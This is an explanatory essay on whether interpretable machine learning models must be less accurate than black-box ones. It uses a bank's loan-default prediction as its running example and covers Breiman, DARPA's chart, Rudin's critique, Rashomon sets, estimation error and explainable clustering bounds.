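# The accuracy-interpretability tradeoff in machine learning, and proposals to separate human understanding from the explanation model

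## What is the accuracy-interpretability tradeoff, and where did the idea come from?

The accuracy-interpretability tradeoff is the idea that machine learning models people can understand tend to predict less accurately than models they can't. A machine learning model is a rule that a computer fits to past cases to predict new ones, such as whether a patient will return to hospital, what an image shows, or whether a borrower will repay. An institution that uses these predictions to decide how to treat someone usually wants to make few errors and to be able to explain its decisions. If the tradeoff holds, it has to give up some of one to get more of the other. The idea has been in print in statistics since at least 2001, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, organised a programme around it in 2016. But in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High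 Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) called it a myth that the tradeoff is necessary, particularly for data whose features already have a plain meaning.

### A lender's two models

A bank might need to predict which loan applicants will default. It has records of several thousand past loans, showing each borrower's age, income, debts, years in the same job, missed payments, and whether they repaid. The bank could use a points card, where a clerk starts from a base score, adds, say, 20 points for five years in the same job, subtracts 15 for each missed payment, and rejects anyone whose total is below a threshold. Or it could use an ensemble of several hundred decision trees, with a computer combining their separate predictions into one.

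Predictive accuracy is how well a model's predictions match true outcomes on data it did not see in training. The bank can measure it by setting aside some of the old loans, fitting both models to the rest, and counting how often each is right about the loans it set aside. It needs separate loans for the test because a large enough model can reproduce its training records without finding any pattern that applies to new borrowers.

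The points card is an interpretable model, meaning its restricted form lets a person follow how it reaches a prediction. The ensemble is a black-box model, whose workings a person cannot follow. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. So even a short points card is a black box to everyone outside the credit bureau if the bureau refuses to publish it.

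Several families of model come up again and again in the argument. A linear model multiplies each feature (a recorded fact such as income) by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field, write it as

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

where the x's are the features, a₀ is a baseline, and the sign and size of each k give the direction and strength of that feature's influence. The points card is a linear model with its weights rounded to whole points. Even here the reading needs some care. When features move together, as age and years in a job do, the separate weights no longer show reliably how much each one contributes.

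A generalized additive model, or GAM, swaps each fixed weight for a curve:

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The bank can plot and inspect each curve. It might find that the risk of default falls with age up to forty and then levels off, a pattern that a single fixed weight on age cannot represent. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions (has the applicant missed a payment? do the debts exceed half a year's income?) that ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction. Ensembles combine many trees. In a random forest, the algorithm grows each tree with some randomness, so that the trees differ, and combines their predictions by vote. In a boosted ensemble, it grows the trees in sequence and fits each new one to the errors of the earlier ones. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs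 and applies a non-linear function to it, and large networks have billions of these weights.

Understanding is hard to measure, so researchers often measure a model's complexity instead, by counting, for example, the leaves in a tree or the features with a non-zero weight in a linear model. Rudin considers sparsity (using few features) a useful measure for tables of data, because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. She adds that sparsity is not useful in some other domains and that no single definition of interpretability will work everywhere. A model's complexity count does not always match how well people understand it. A points card with four hundred lines is still a linear model, but a clerk could not say what drives its scores.

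Suppose now that the bank trains twenty candidate models and plots each one's predictive accuracy against its complexity. It can discard any model that another candidate beats on one measure and at least equals on the other. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, where the bank can gain accuracy only by accepting more complexity, and reduce complexity only by accepting less accuracy. The tradeoff is a claim about how complex the frontier's most accurate model is. If that model is the big ensemble, the bank has to choose between accuracy and simplicity. If a ten-line card predicts just as well, the ensemble is not on the frontier and the bank has no reason to use it.

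### Two tradeoffs that share a name

Say the bank chooses the ensemble, and rejected applicants ask for reasons. The bank can train a second model, perhaps a small decision tree, to predict the ensemble's outputs instead of the real loan outcomes. This is an explanation model, which is a simpler model built to approximate and describe a black box. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the black box's, for instance the share of applicants on whom the tree and the ensemble agree.

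A new tension appears here. A tree with three leaves is easy to read but will often disagree with the ensemble, while a tree with two hundred leaves may agree nearly always and be almost as hard to read as the ensemble itself. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, called this the fidelity-interpretability tradeoff and gave it a formula. Their method, LIME, explains one prediction at a time. For a case x and a black box f, it selects the explanation

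ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

G is a class of simple models, such as linear ones. L measures how badly a candidate g reproduces f's outputs on cases near x, with πₓ giving nearer cases more weight. Ω measures the complexity of g, such as a tree's depth or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. To explain one refusal, LIME would generate altered versions of the applicant's record, run the ensemble on each, and fit a short linear model to the results. Ribeiro and colleagues treated Ω as a hard limit, allowing at most K features and setting Ω to infinity for anything longer. Whoever picks K therefore decides by hand how much fidelity to give up for brevity.

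That formula does not include the true outcome, whether the applicant went on to default. This separates the fidelity-interpretability tradeoff from the accuracy-interpretability tradeoff, which concerns how well the bank's deployed model predicts defaults. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey covering about four hundred works, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) first discuss the tradeoff between a deployed model's performance and its interpretability, and separately call the tension over explanations the "approximation dilemma". A few pages later, though, they refer back to "a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy" and define it as simplicity against exhaustiveness in describing a system's internal functioning, which is a matter of fidelity.

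A tree can explain an ensemble very well and still be about as bad as the ensemble at deciding on loans. If the ensemble is right about only 600 of 1,000 test loans and the tree agrees with it on 980, the tree has 98% fidelity. But its predictive accuracy must be between 58% and 62%, because it copies nearly all of the ensemble's mistakes.

The opposite is also possible. Suppose a better ensemble is right about 800 of 1,000 loans, and a points card fitted to the real outcomes is also right about 800. If their errors fall on different applicants, they disagree about 400. The bank could deploy the card without losing accuracy. But if it kept the ensemble and used the card to explain its decisions, the explanation would be wrong about the ensemble's decision for two applicants in five.

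Fidelity usually means only that an explanation model's outputs match the original's, so even a high-fidelity explanation can use quite different features. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Because those features correlate with race in the data, an explanation model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule based on race, which would mislead a judge about how the original model works. Rudin thinks this may have happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to scores from COMPAS, a secret risk model that American courts use, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin would rather call such models summaries of predictions than explanations.

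A better explanation tree therefore doesn't change the accuracy or opacity of the bank's ensemble. Anyone who has to explain a black box faces the fidelity problem, even in a domain where an interpretable model would have predicted equally well. The data scientist Bernease Herman took up this problem in 2017, distinguishing explanations that are as faithful as their form allows from explanations made less faithful to suit the user.

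### Breiman and the Occam dilemma

The best-known early statement of the accuracy-interpretability tradeoff comes from Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had helped invent the random forest and a standard method for growing decision trees. Breiman wrote *Statistical Modeling* (2001) for fellow statisticians, and interpretability was not its main subject. The paper divides the profession into two cultures. One, which Breiman estimated to include 98% of statisticians, assumes that a particular kind of equation generated the data and estimates its terms. The other treats the process behind the data as unknown and judges a model only by how well it predicts. Breiman wanted statisticians to take the second culture seriously, and presented the conflict between simplicity and accuracy as one of three lessons from its recent successes.

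Breiman described the conflict with school grades, giving decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. He had once shown a large tree to a meeting of Colorado judges to explain delays in criminal trials. One of its splits set apart a slow district, District N, and Breiman later overheard a judge say he had known the people there were dragging their feet. Random forests got an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can trace how a hundred trees arrived at a vote. Breiman called this the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler accounts are better, and concluded that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". He advised pursuing accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

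Breiman supported the grades by comparing forests with single trees on ten data sets, measuring error on held-out cases. The forest's error was 2.9% against the tree's 5.9% on breast cancer records, and 3.4% against 12.4% on recognising letters. On diabetes records, however, the two were close, at 24.2% and 25.3%. The diabetes result may be the most relevant to a bank, because loan records resemble medical records more than they resemble pictures of letters. Two people with the same entries can have different outcomes, and no model can remove that part of the error.

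Breiman's comparison also depends on which simple models he included. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that the single trees all came from CART, the algorithm Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. CART grows and prunes a tree by rules of thumb, without searching for the best tree of a given size. A weak result for CART therefore shows only that CART did not find an accurate small tree, not that none exists. Rudin thinks the only other models Breiman counted as simple were linear ones, which leaves out GAMs and their curves. Rudin grants that the computers of the time could hardly have run the searches that are now routine, and also argues on theoretical grounds that when many different models predict about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. Breiman's figures establish that forests beat CART trees, often by a lot, but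 they are not enough to establish his more general statement about simple functions.

### The DARPA chart and its descendants

Most people now encounter the tradeoff as a picture. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, trace it to a 2013 statistics textbook by James and co-authors, which compared methods by interpretability and flexibility (the range of patterns a method can fit). Later authors replaced flexibility with accuracy, which turned a statement about what models can fit into a prediction of how well they will perform.

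DARPA's version became the most influential. In its 2016 call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the agency described "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It wrote that often the best performers, such as deep learning (neural networks with many layers), are the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, are less accurate. The next day the programme's manager presented the call to prospective applicants. His slides, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), include a chart that plots more than a dozen families of technique, with prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal. Neither axis has units, and the word "notional" is printed beside explainability. Gunning and Aha included the chart again in their 2019 *AI Magazine* article, *DARPA's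 Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, and also described it as notional.

The chart was meant to show what DARPA wanted to buy, which was techniques that would be more explainable without losing accuracy. Gunning listed three routes: changing neural networks so that they learn explainable features, developing better interpretable models, and "model induction", or inferring an explainable model from any black box by experimenting on it. Model induction produces explanation models, and DARPA's call cites LIME as an example. Putting model induction on the same axes as the other two routes implies that a readable description of a black box makes the black box itself more readable. That is fair only to the extent that the description has high fidelity, which the chart doesn't show.

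Surveys have since redrawn the picture. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call their version tentative and shade a region where they expect explanation techniques to ease the tradeoff. Herm and colleagues merged the published rankings into one and found that they largely agreed. Deep neural networks were ranked as the most accurate and most opaque, followed by ensembles, support vector machines (which separate classes by the widest possible margin), decision trees, and linear regression. They also observed that other authors regularly cite these rankings as motivation, although nobody had validated them on real data for a specific application or checked them with the people who use the models. The rankings therefore show agreement among experts' impressions, and some of the experts had read each other's work. When Herm and colleagues ran two experiments with users, one of them comparing five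 kinds of model on two data sets, the tradeoff was much less gradual than the usual curve and varied with the situation, for example with the complexity of the data.

Mumuni and Mumuni note in the caption to their version that the low position of rules and linear models assumes a complex problem, and that these models compete well on simpler ones. The most recent version comes from physics, in Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler's *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026). They return to something close to the textbook's axis and plot interpretability against expressivity, so they make no direct claim about accuracy. They also place ensembles of decision trees towards the interpretable side, as "somewhat interpretable", whereas Breiman had given forests an F. The bank's ensemble would therefore count as fairly readable on their chart.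 They warn that the ranking is subjective, which seems right.

### The expressivity argument and Rudin's objection

Behind the pictures there is an argument that does not depend on any of them. Gambhir and colleagues define one model as more expressive than another if it can approximate every function the other can. Let G be the set of functions a points card can represent and F the larger set open to an ensemble, with G contained in F. Then

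lowest error in F ≤ lowest error in G

since every function in G is available in F as well. The inequality becomes strict when the real pattern lies outside G. Suppose that among people with irregular incomes those with heavy debts default, while among people with steady incomes it is those with light debts who default, perhaps because they have little practice in managing credit. A card gives heavy debt the same points whatever the applicant's income, so it cannot get both groups right, and an ensemble of trees can. Interpretability requires a restricted form, the argument runs, so it risks shutting out the best function, and the more intricate the world is, the greater the risk. Language is the example Gambhir and colleagues choose: its structure is unknown and very complex, which is why highly expressive networks suit it.

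But the inequality compares the best function in each set, while the bank has only the function its algorithm finds from a few thousand loans. The inequality also allows the best functions to be equally accurate. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues therefore say that more complex models are more accurate if the function to be learned is itself complex, the data spread widely over the possible values of each feature, and there are enough data for a complex model to exploit. Otherwise, they expect the added complexity to be a hindrance. They agree with Rudin that the general statement is false for well-structured data with good features, which they call fairly common in industry. Supporters who state the tradeoff carefully therefore make it conditional, but a chart that ranks families of models without naming a problem omits the conditions.

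Rudin reproduced DARPA's chart to criticize it, objecting that it was not based on data and that its axes have no quantities. The chart appears to show an experiment in which someone ran many algorithms on one fixed data set, but Rudin argues that it is unclear which algorithms would produce such a smooth curve, or whether comparing a tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would be a fair test of interpretable models. Anyone can create a tradeoff by removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse, but analysts don't work that way on real problems. Rudin reports that on structured data with meaningful features, there is often no significant difference between complex classifiers and much simpler ones once the analyst has prepared the data properly.

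DARPA had already conceded that the chart was notional, so the complaint about missing data applies mostly to people who later cited it as a finding. The complaint also doesn't affect the expressivity argument, which is mathematical and doesn't depend on the chart. The objection about the fixed data set is more damaging. In practice, an analyst fits a model, looks at what it has learned, corrects the data and fits again, and a model that people can read makes each round more productive. Rudin had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and the most accurate predictors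 they found were sparse models built up over those rounds. This is one project with unusually messy records, described by a participant, but it shows one way interpretability could raise accuracy. The expressivity argument doesn't account for this because it takes the data as given.

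## When must an interpretable model be less accurate?

Restricting a model's form can raise its error in one way and lower it in another, and an interpretable model has to be less accurate only when the increase is larger. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) worked out when that happens without defining interpretability. They start from the set H of all models a learning algorithm could return, and assume that somebody can judge whether each one is interpretable. The interpretable models form a smaller set, H_I. Enforcing interpretability means choosing from H_I instead of H.

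For the lender, H could be all ensembles of trees. H includes points cards, because a points card is an ensemble of one-question trees that each add or subtract points. H_I could be the cards with at most ten lines or the single trees with at most eight leaves, and the same results hold for either. They would also hold for an arbitrary restriction, such as allowing only ensembles with an odd number of trees, because they follow from having fewer models to choose from and don't depend on human understanding.

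### Approximation error and estimation error

Write R(h) for the probability that model h is wrong about a new applicant, and R*(H) for the lowest such error of any model in H. After seeing m past loans, the algorithm returns some model ĥ. Dziugaite and colleagues split its error into two parts:

R(ĥ) = R*(H) + [ R(ĥ) − R*(H) ]

R*(H) is the approximation error. It stays the same however many loan records the bank collects, and it includes defaults that nobody could have foreseen. The part in brackets is the estimation error. It arises because the bank chose its model using a limited sample, and some patterns in any sample are due to chance.

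Choosing from H_I can't lower the approximation error, because every model in H_I is also in H. But it can lower the estimation error. Suppose the algorithm returns the model with the fewest errors on the past loans. If that model does worse on new applicants than the best one in the class, then its error on the sample must be lower than its true error, or the best model's must be higher. The estimation error is therefore at most twice the largest gap between any model's sample error and its true error in the class. Since H_I is contained in H, its largest gap can't be bigger than H's, and it may be smaller because fewer models could fit the accidents of the sample.

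The usual measure of how much a class can fit is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. Take the rules that refuse everyone whose debts exceed some threshold. One of these rules can refuse any single applicant and another can accept the same person. With two applicants, though, no rule of this kind refuses the one with smaller debts and accepts the other, so the VC dimension is one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

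largest gap ≤ c × √( (VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / m )

where c is a constant. Quadrupling the number of loans roughly halves this limit.

Which model is more accurate can depend on the number of past loans, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the best possible card misclassifies 20% of applicants and the best possible ensemble misclassifies 18%. Suppose also that, with 1,000 past loans, estimation error adds 1 percentage point to the card's error rate and 5 to the ensemble's, and that both additions shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of loans.

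| Past loans | Points card | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 + 1 = 21% | 18 + 5 = 23% |
| 4,000 | 20 + 0.5 = 20.5% | 18 + 2.5 = 20.5% |
| 100,000 | 20 + 0.1 = 20.1% | 18 + 0.5 = 18.5% |

The card is more accurate on the small sample, equally accurate at 4,000 loans and less accurate on the large sample. With still more loans, its disadvantage approaches 2 points, which is the difference in approximation error. Two banks with the same kind of customers could therefore correctly report opposite findings about the tradeoff because their samples differ in size.

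### When the restriction costs accuracy

If the bank has far more loans than the VC dimension of H, the estimation error is small even without the constraint, so requiring a card can barely reduce it. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that in this case there is a tradeoff if and only if the constraint appreciably raises the approximation error.

With fewer loans, the answer also depends on the data. The VC dimension reflects the worst possible arrangement of cases and labels, so a class with a huge or even infinite VC dimension can behave like a small one on the applicants a bank actually sees. In that case the ensemble overfits little, and using the card again does little to reduce overfitting. If the ensemble can overfit substantially, the card may match or beat its accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues think this explains why some researchers report that interpretability reduces accuracy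 and others report that it improves it.

They also describe how a much smaller class of models can be less accurate even on a moderate sample. When the best model in a class makes almost no errors, estimation error can shrink in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m), where C is the class's capacity and m is the number of examples. Suppose a network has capacity 100, a simpler model has capacity 25, and there are 10,000 examples. If the best network is nearly perfect, its estimation error is on the order of 100/10,000, or 1%. If the best simple model still makes a fair number of mistakes, its estimation error is on the order of √(25/10,000), or 5%. The simple model then has a larger estimation error, in addition to the mistakes that even the best model in its class makes. This is most likely where the right answer is nearly certain, as when recognising an object in a photograph.

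Dziugaite and colleagues assume that what counts as interpretable doesn't depend on the training sample. A bank that fits several models, looks at them and then decides which ones it can read violates this assumption, and they don't resolve that case. This matters in practice because Rudin recommends inspecting fitted models and revising them.

### The Rashomon set

The bank can't calculate the difference in approximation error because it doesn't know the best card or the best ensemble. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, asked whether an analyst could tell that a good simple model exists before finding one. They used the Rashomon set, named after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Breiman had borrowed the film's title to describe how many different models often fit the same data about equally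 well.

Let L̂(f) be the error of model f on the training data, and f̂ the model in a class F with the lowest such error. For a tolerance θ of zero or more, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

If the best ensemble is wrong about 18% of the past loans and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong about at most 19%. The true Rashomon set is defined the same way, but with the true error in place of the training error. It matters more to the bank, but nobody can compute it.

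Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, defines a tradeoff as the case where this set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. If R(F, θ) does contain an interpretable model, the bank can use it and lose at most θ in accuracy; otherwise, every interpretable model loses more than θ. Whether a tradeoff exists therefore depends on how much accuracy the bank is willing to lose. If the best card has 20% error and the best ensemble 18%, a bank that can accept one extra point of error faces a tradeoff, but a bank that can accept three does not.

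The argument that a large Rashomon set should contain simple models begins with a complex class F₂ and a simpler class F₁ inside it. For example, F₂ could be linear models with any weights, and F₁ scoring systems with a few whole-number weights. Suppose that at least one simple model lies in the true Rashomon set of F₂ at tolerance γ. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε, Semenova and colleagues prove that

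L(f₂*) − √( (log|F₁| + log(2/ε)) / 2n ) ≤ L̂(f̂₁) ≤ L(f₂*) + γ + √( log(1/ε) / 2n )

Here L(f₂*) is the lowest true error in the complex class, L̂(f̂₁) is the lowest training error in the simple class, |F₁| is the number of simple models and n is the number of cases. With a million possible cards, 5,000 loans and ε at 5%, the margin is about 4.2 points on the low side and γ plus 1.7 points on the high side. The margin depends on the number of possible cards but not on the size of the complex class.

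This result assumes that a good simple model exists, which is what the bank wanted to find out. To see when one is likely to exist, Semenova and colleagues imagine drawing the simple models at random from the complex class. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of a class that lies in its Rashomon set. If the ratio is r, the chance that none of N random draws is in the set is about (1 − r)^N. In a class of 100,000 models with a ratio of 1%, 526 draws are enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. With a ratio of 0.1%, 5,156 draws are needed.

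Simple models are not chosen at random in practice, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. Their more realistic version has two conditions. First, error must vary smoothly, so that two models a distance δ apart differ in error by at most Kδ for some constant K. Second, every good complex model must have a simple model within distance δ. The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls of radius δ that can be centered on its members. A larger set has room for more balls, so it is guaranteed to contain more simple models.

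The approximation condition guarantees a simple model within δ of the best complex model, and smoothness limits that simple model's extra error to Kδ. So at any tolerance of Kδ or more, a good simple model exists even if the Rashomon set is small, and a large set only means there are more such models.

It is less clear whether the condition holds for models that people can read. Semenova and colleagues list known results on how well one class of functions can approximate another. In one, step functions on a fixed grid approximate smooth functions with an error proportional to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of steps and d the number of features. With ten features, halving the error requires 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many steps. Such functions are simple in a mathematical sense, but they would not be useful to a clerk who had to read them.

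### Noise as a source of simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that so many models are about equally good because outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. They describe four steps by which this noise leaves an analyst with many good models to choose from.

Noise first makes a model's measured error more variable. Suppose noise flips each outcome with probability ρ, below one half. A model whose error rate was e without noise then has an error rate of e + ρ(1 − 2e). At ρ = 20%, a model that was wrong 10% of the time is wrong 26% of the time, and the variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.

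Higher variance makes training error a less reliable estimate of error on new cases. For every model in the true Rashomon set, the 2023 paper bounds the gap between true and training error by an expression whose main term grows with the standard deviation of the loss. The analyst sees the gap when testing on held-out data and moves to a simpler class of models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this on four data sets by flipping outcomes to add noise and using cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out portions) to choose the depth of a CART tree. The chosen depth fell as the noise increased.

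In the last step, the simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio. Adding a level to a tree multiplies the number of bad trees faster than the number of good ones. Semenova and colleagues computed the ratio on 14 data sets for trees of depth one to seven, and it fell as the trees got deeper. They argue that when a larger share of the models in the class are good, the analyst may well find an even simpler one that performs as well.

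Noise also shrinks the difference between any two models' true errors more directly, whatever the analyst does. Flipping each outcome with probability ρ multiplies the difference by 1 − 2ρ. If ρ is 0.2, models with 10% and 14% error before the noise have 26% and 28.4% after it, so a gap of 4 points becomes 2.4. A bank that tolerates a gap of 3 points would reject the second model on clean data but accept it on noisy data.

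Experiments support this. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 data sets, with 25 random draws at each noise level, and enumerated the good trees of depth four each time. On average, the Rashomon set contained more trees as noise increased. They also prove that the Rashomon ratio rises with noise for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, though with noise in the features rather than the outcomes.

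Rudin's 2025 reply to Breiman uses these results to argue that the Rashomon effect "nullifies the Occam Dilemma". Breiman had described both the effect and the dilemma, but Rudin argues that they can't both be strong on the same problem. Rudin says this requires enough noise to produce a large Rashomon set, and a simpler class that can represent functions from the complex class well enough.

Rudin exempts problems with little noise, such as computer vision and language. The correct label for an image of a chair is always the same, so a more complex model can keep getting closer to it. Lending is not exempt. *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), an account of a talk by Rudin published by the operations research society INFORMS, groups it with healthcare and criminal justice as a domain where identical inputs can lead to different outcomes.

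### Gaps in the argument from noise

A high Rashomon ratio doesn't by itself show that a class contains an accurate model. The ratio compares each model with the best one in its own class, so a class containing only one model has a ratio of 100% even if that model is useless. The analyst's test on held-out data shows whether the simpler trees are good enough. This test is Dziugaite and colleagues' comparison of total error, and it can also favour the complex class.

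The proof that shallower trees have a higher ratio also requires a demanding condition. Every leaf of every good tree must classify more cases correctly than incorrectly, by at least θ times the size of the data set. At a tolerance of one percentage point, a full tree of depth seven would need a surplus of 1% of all cases in each of its 128 leaves, which is impossible. Semenova and colleagues say the condition usually holds in practice, but this can be true only of fairly shallow trees or small tolerances. Their evidence for deeper trees comes from their measurements.

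The 2019 and 2023 results also don't fully fit together, because the 2019 approximation theorem requires a smooth measure of error, while the 2023 classification results count right and wrong predictions. That count isn't smooth, since a tiny change in a model's score near the threshold can turn an acceptance into a refusal. The 2023 paper acknowledges that it is unclear how to extend its results to the smoother measures used in classification, and that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. An analyst with noisy data can therefore conclude only that the Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. That is a good reason to look for one, and Semenova and colleagues suggest an easy preliminary check, running several standard algorithms to see whether they perform about equally well.

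If simple models can't approximate the good complex ones, noise makes the tradeoff smaller without removing it. In the earlier case, heavy debts predict default among applicants with irregular incomes, and light debts predict it among those with steady incomes. If the four combinations are equally common, an ensemble can get all four right and a points card at most three, so their lowest possible errors are 0% and 25%. If noise then flips 20% of the outcomes, the errors rise to 20% and 35%, and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 15. The gap remains because every good ensemble, even if there are thousands, combines income with debts in a way the card can't.

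A tree with four leaves, however, is as accurate as the ensemble. It splits on income and then on debts. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on both the data and which readable forms the bank will accept, and a result about cards is little evidence about small trees.

Language fits the division into noisy and non-noisy problems less well than Rudin's account suggests. Predicting the next word is noisy by Rudin's definition, because the same opening words can continue in many ways, yet large networks do it far better than small models. The other condition, that a simple model can come close to the complex one, seems not to hold here, so noise alone is not enough to predict that the tradeoff will vanish.

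### Clustering, where the price has a proof

For clustering, mathematicians have worked out how much worse the result can be, in the worst case, when the model must be interpretable. A clustering algorithm divides cases into k groups of similar ones. The bank might use it to sort customers into ten types. In k-medians, the algorithm picks k centres and tries to minimise the total distance from each case to its nearest centre, while in k-means it minimises the total squared distance. There is no true outcome to predict, so this total, called the cost, takes the place of error. The cost is measured on the same data the algorithm divides, so there is no estimation error for a restriction to reduce, and the restriction can only leave the lowest possible cost unchanged or raise it.

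The best groups usually have boundaries that mix many features, which makes them hard to describe. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues, 2020) proposed using a tree with k leaves, one for each group. Each step in the tree checks one feature against a threshold, for example whether a customer's income is above 30,000. The price of explainability is the highest ratio, across all data sets, of the cost of the best such tree to the cost of the best unrestricted clustering.

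They proved that for both problems, the tree's error relative to the unrestricted clustering grows at least in proportion to log k. Their construction places k centres at random corners of a high-dimensional cube and surrounds each with a tight group of points. Every threshold separates some points from their own centre, and the tree then assigns them to a distant one. A tree that separates k centres needs about log₂ k levels, and each level adds error comparable to the total error of the unrestricted clustering.

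In *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) determined the price for k-medians almost exactly. It is at most 1 + H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1). This upper limit is about 3.8 for ten groups and 6.2 for a hundred. For large k, the price is at least (1 − o(1)) ln k, where o(1) shrinks towards zero as k grows. The upper limit also grows like ln k, so the two limits nearly coincide.

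A simple method achieves the upper limit on average. It starts from an unrestricted clustering and draws random thresholds, keeping those that separate at least two cluster centres still in the same branch, until each centre has its own leaf. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that an AI research agent proved that a method without randomness can achieve the same limit. That method is suited to cases where the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed.

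For the lower bound, Gupta and colleagues put one centre at the origin and surrounded it closely with points, one for each feature. Every other centre lies away from the origin along a chosen subset of the features. To separate such a centre from the one at the origin, the tree must cut along a feature in that subset, and each such cut also assigns one of the nearby points to a distant centre. They chose the subsets so that no small set of cuts separates all the other centres from the origin, which forces any tree to assign many points to distant centres.

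For k-means, the loss in accuracy is much larger, because squaring the distances gives large ones more weight. The loss grows at least in proportion to k, the number of groups, and at most in proportion to k ln ln k. These bounds are close for any realistic k because ln ln k grows so slowly. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is correct, and *SpEx* (2025) still gives the same range.

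Here the constraint provably makes the clustering worse, but the proof concerns the worst possible data set. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) points out that these bounds hold however well the data are clustered, and introduces a ratio that describes how well a tree can do on a particular mixture of groups. The price of explainability also falls when there are few features. Gupta and colleagues cite a result by Charikar and Hu that limits the k-means price to k^(1 − 2/d), times some logarithmic factors, for d features. With two features, only the logarithmic factors remain.

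Small changes to the constraint also matter. Makarychev and Shan (2021), in *Explainable k-means. Don't be greedy, plant bigger trees!*, let the tree have (1 + δ)k leaves instead of exactly k, for some δ between 0 and 1. This cuts the worst-case k-means error from roughly k times that of the best unrestricted clustering to roughly log² k times. The bank could get the better guarantee by allowing, say, 110 types of customer instead of 100, which hardly makes the tree harder to read. More flexible trees can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, according to *SpEx*, though they are arguably less explainable.

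### A simple model can exist and still be hard to find

Even when a good readable model exists, finding it may take too much computation. Dziugaite and colleagues treat this as a separate source of error, called optimization error. One example involves rules of the form "refuse if (A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)", where each letter is a yes-or-no fact about the applicant and each bracket may contain any number of facts. Even when a rule of this form fits the data perfectly, no algorithm can always find a low-error rule of this form in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of facts, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

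The task becomes feasible once the bank gives up the readable form. Every rule of this kind is equivalent to a long list of conditions that must all hold, each requiring at least one of three facts to be true. An algorithm can create a new feature for each possible triple and learn the list quickly. With 20 yes-or-no facts and their negations, there are 40³, or 64,000, triples. The long list makes the same predictions as the short rule, so the approximation error is zero for both. If the bank insists on the short form, it loses accuracy only because it can't find the right short rule. The long form needs more data, however, because it has many more possible conditions.

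Small decision trees raise the same difficulty. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, describe a construction that shows why. Suppose a bank's records show that each past defaulter had one or more warning flags, such as a missed payment or a recent change of address, and that one borrower who repaid had none. The bank wants the shortest list of flags such that refusing anyone with a listed flag would have been right for all these borrowers. The list must therefore include at least one flag from each defaulter. Finding the shortest such list is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found an efficient method.

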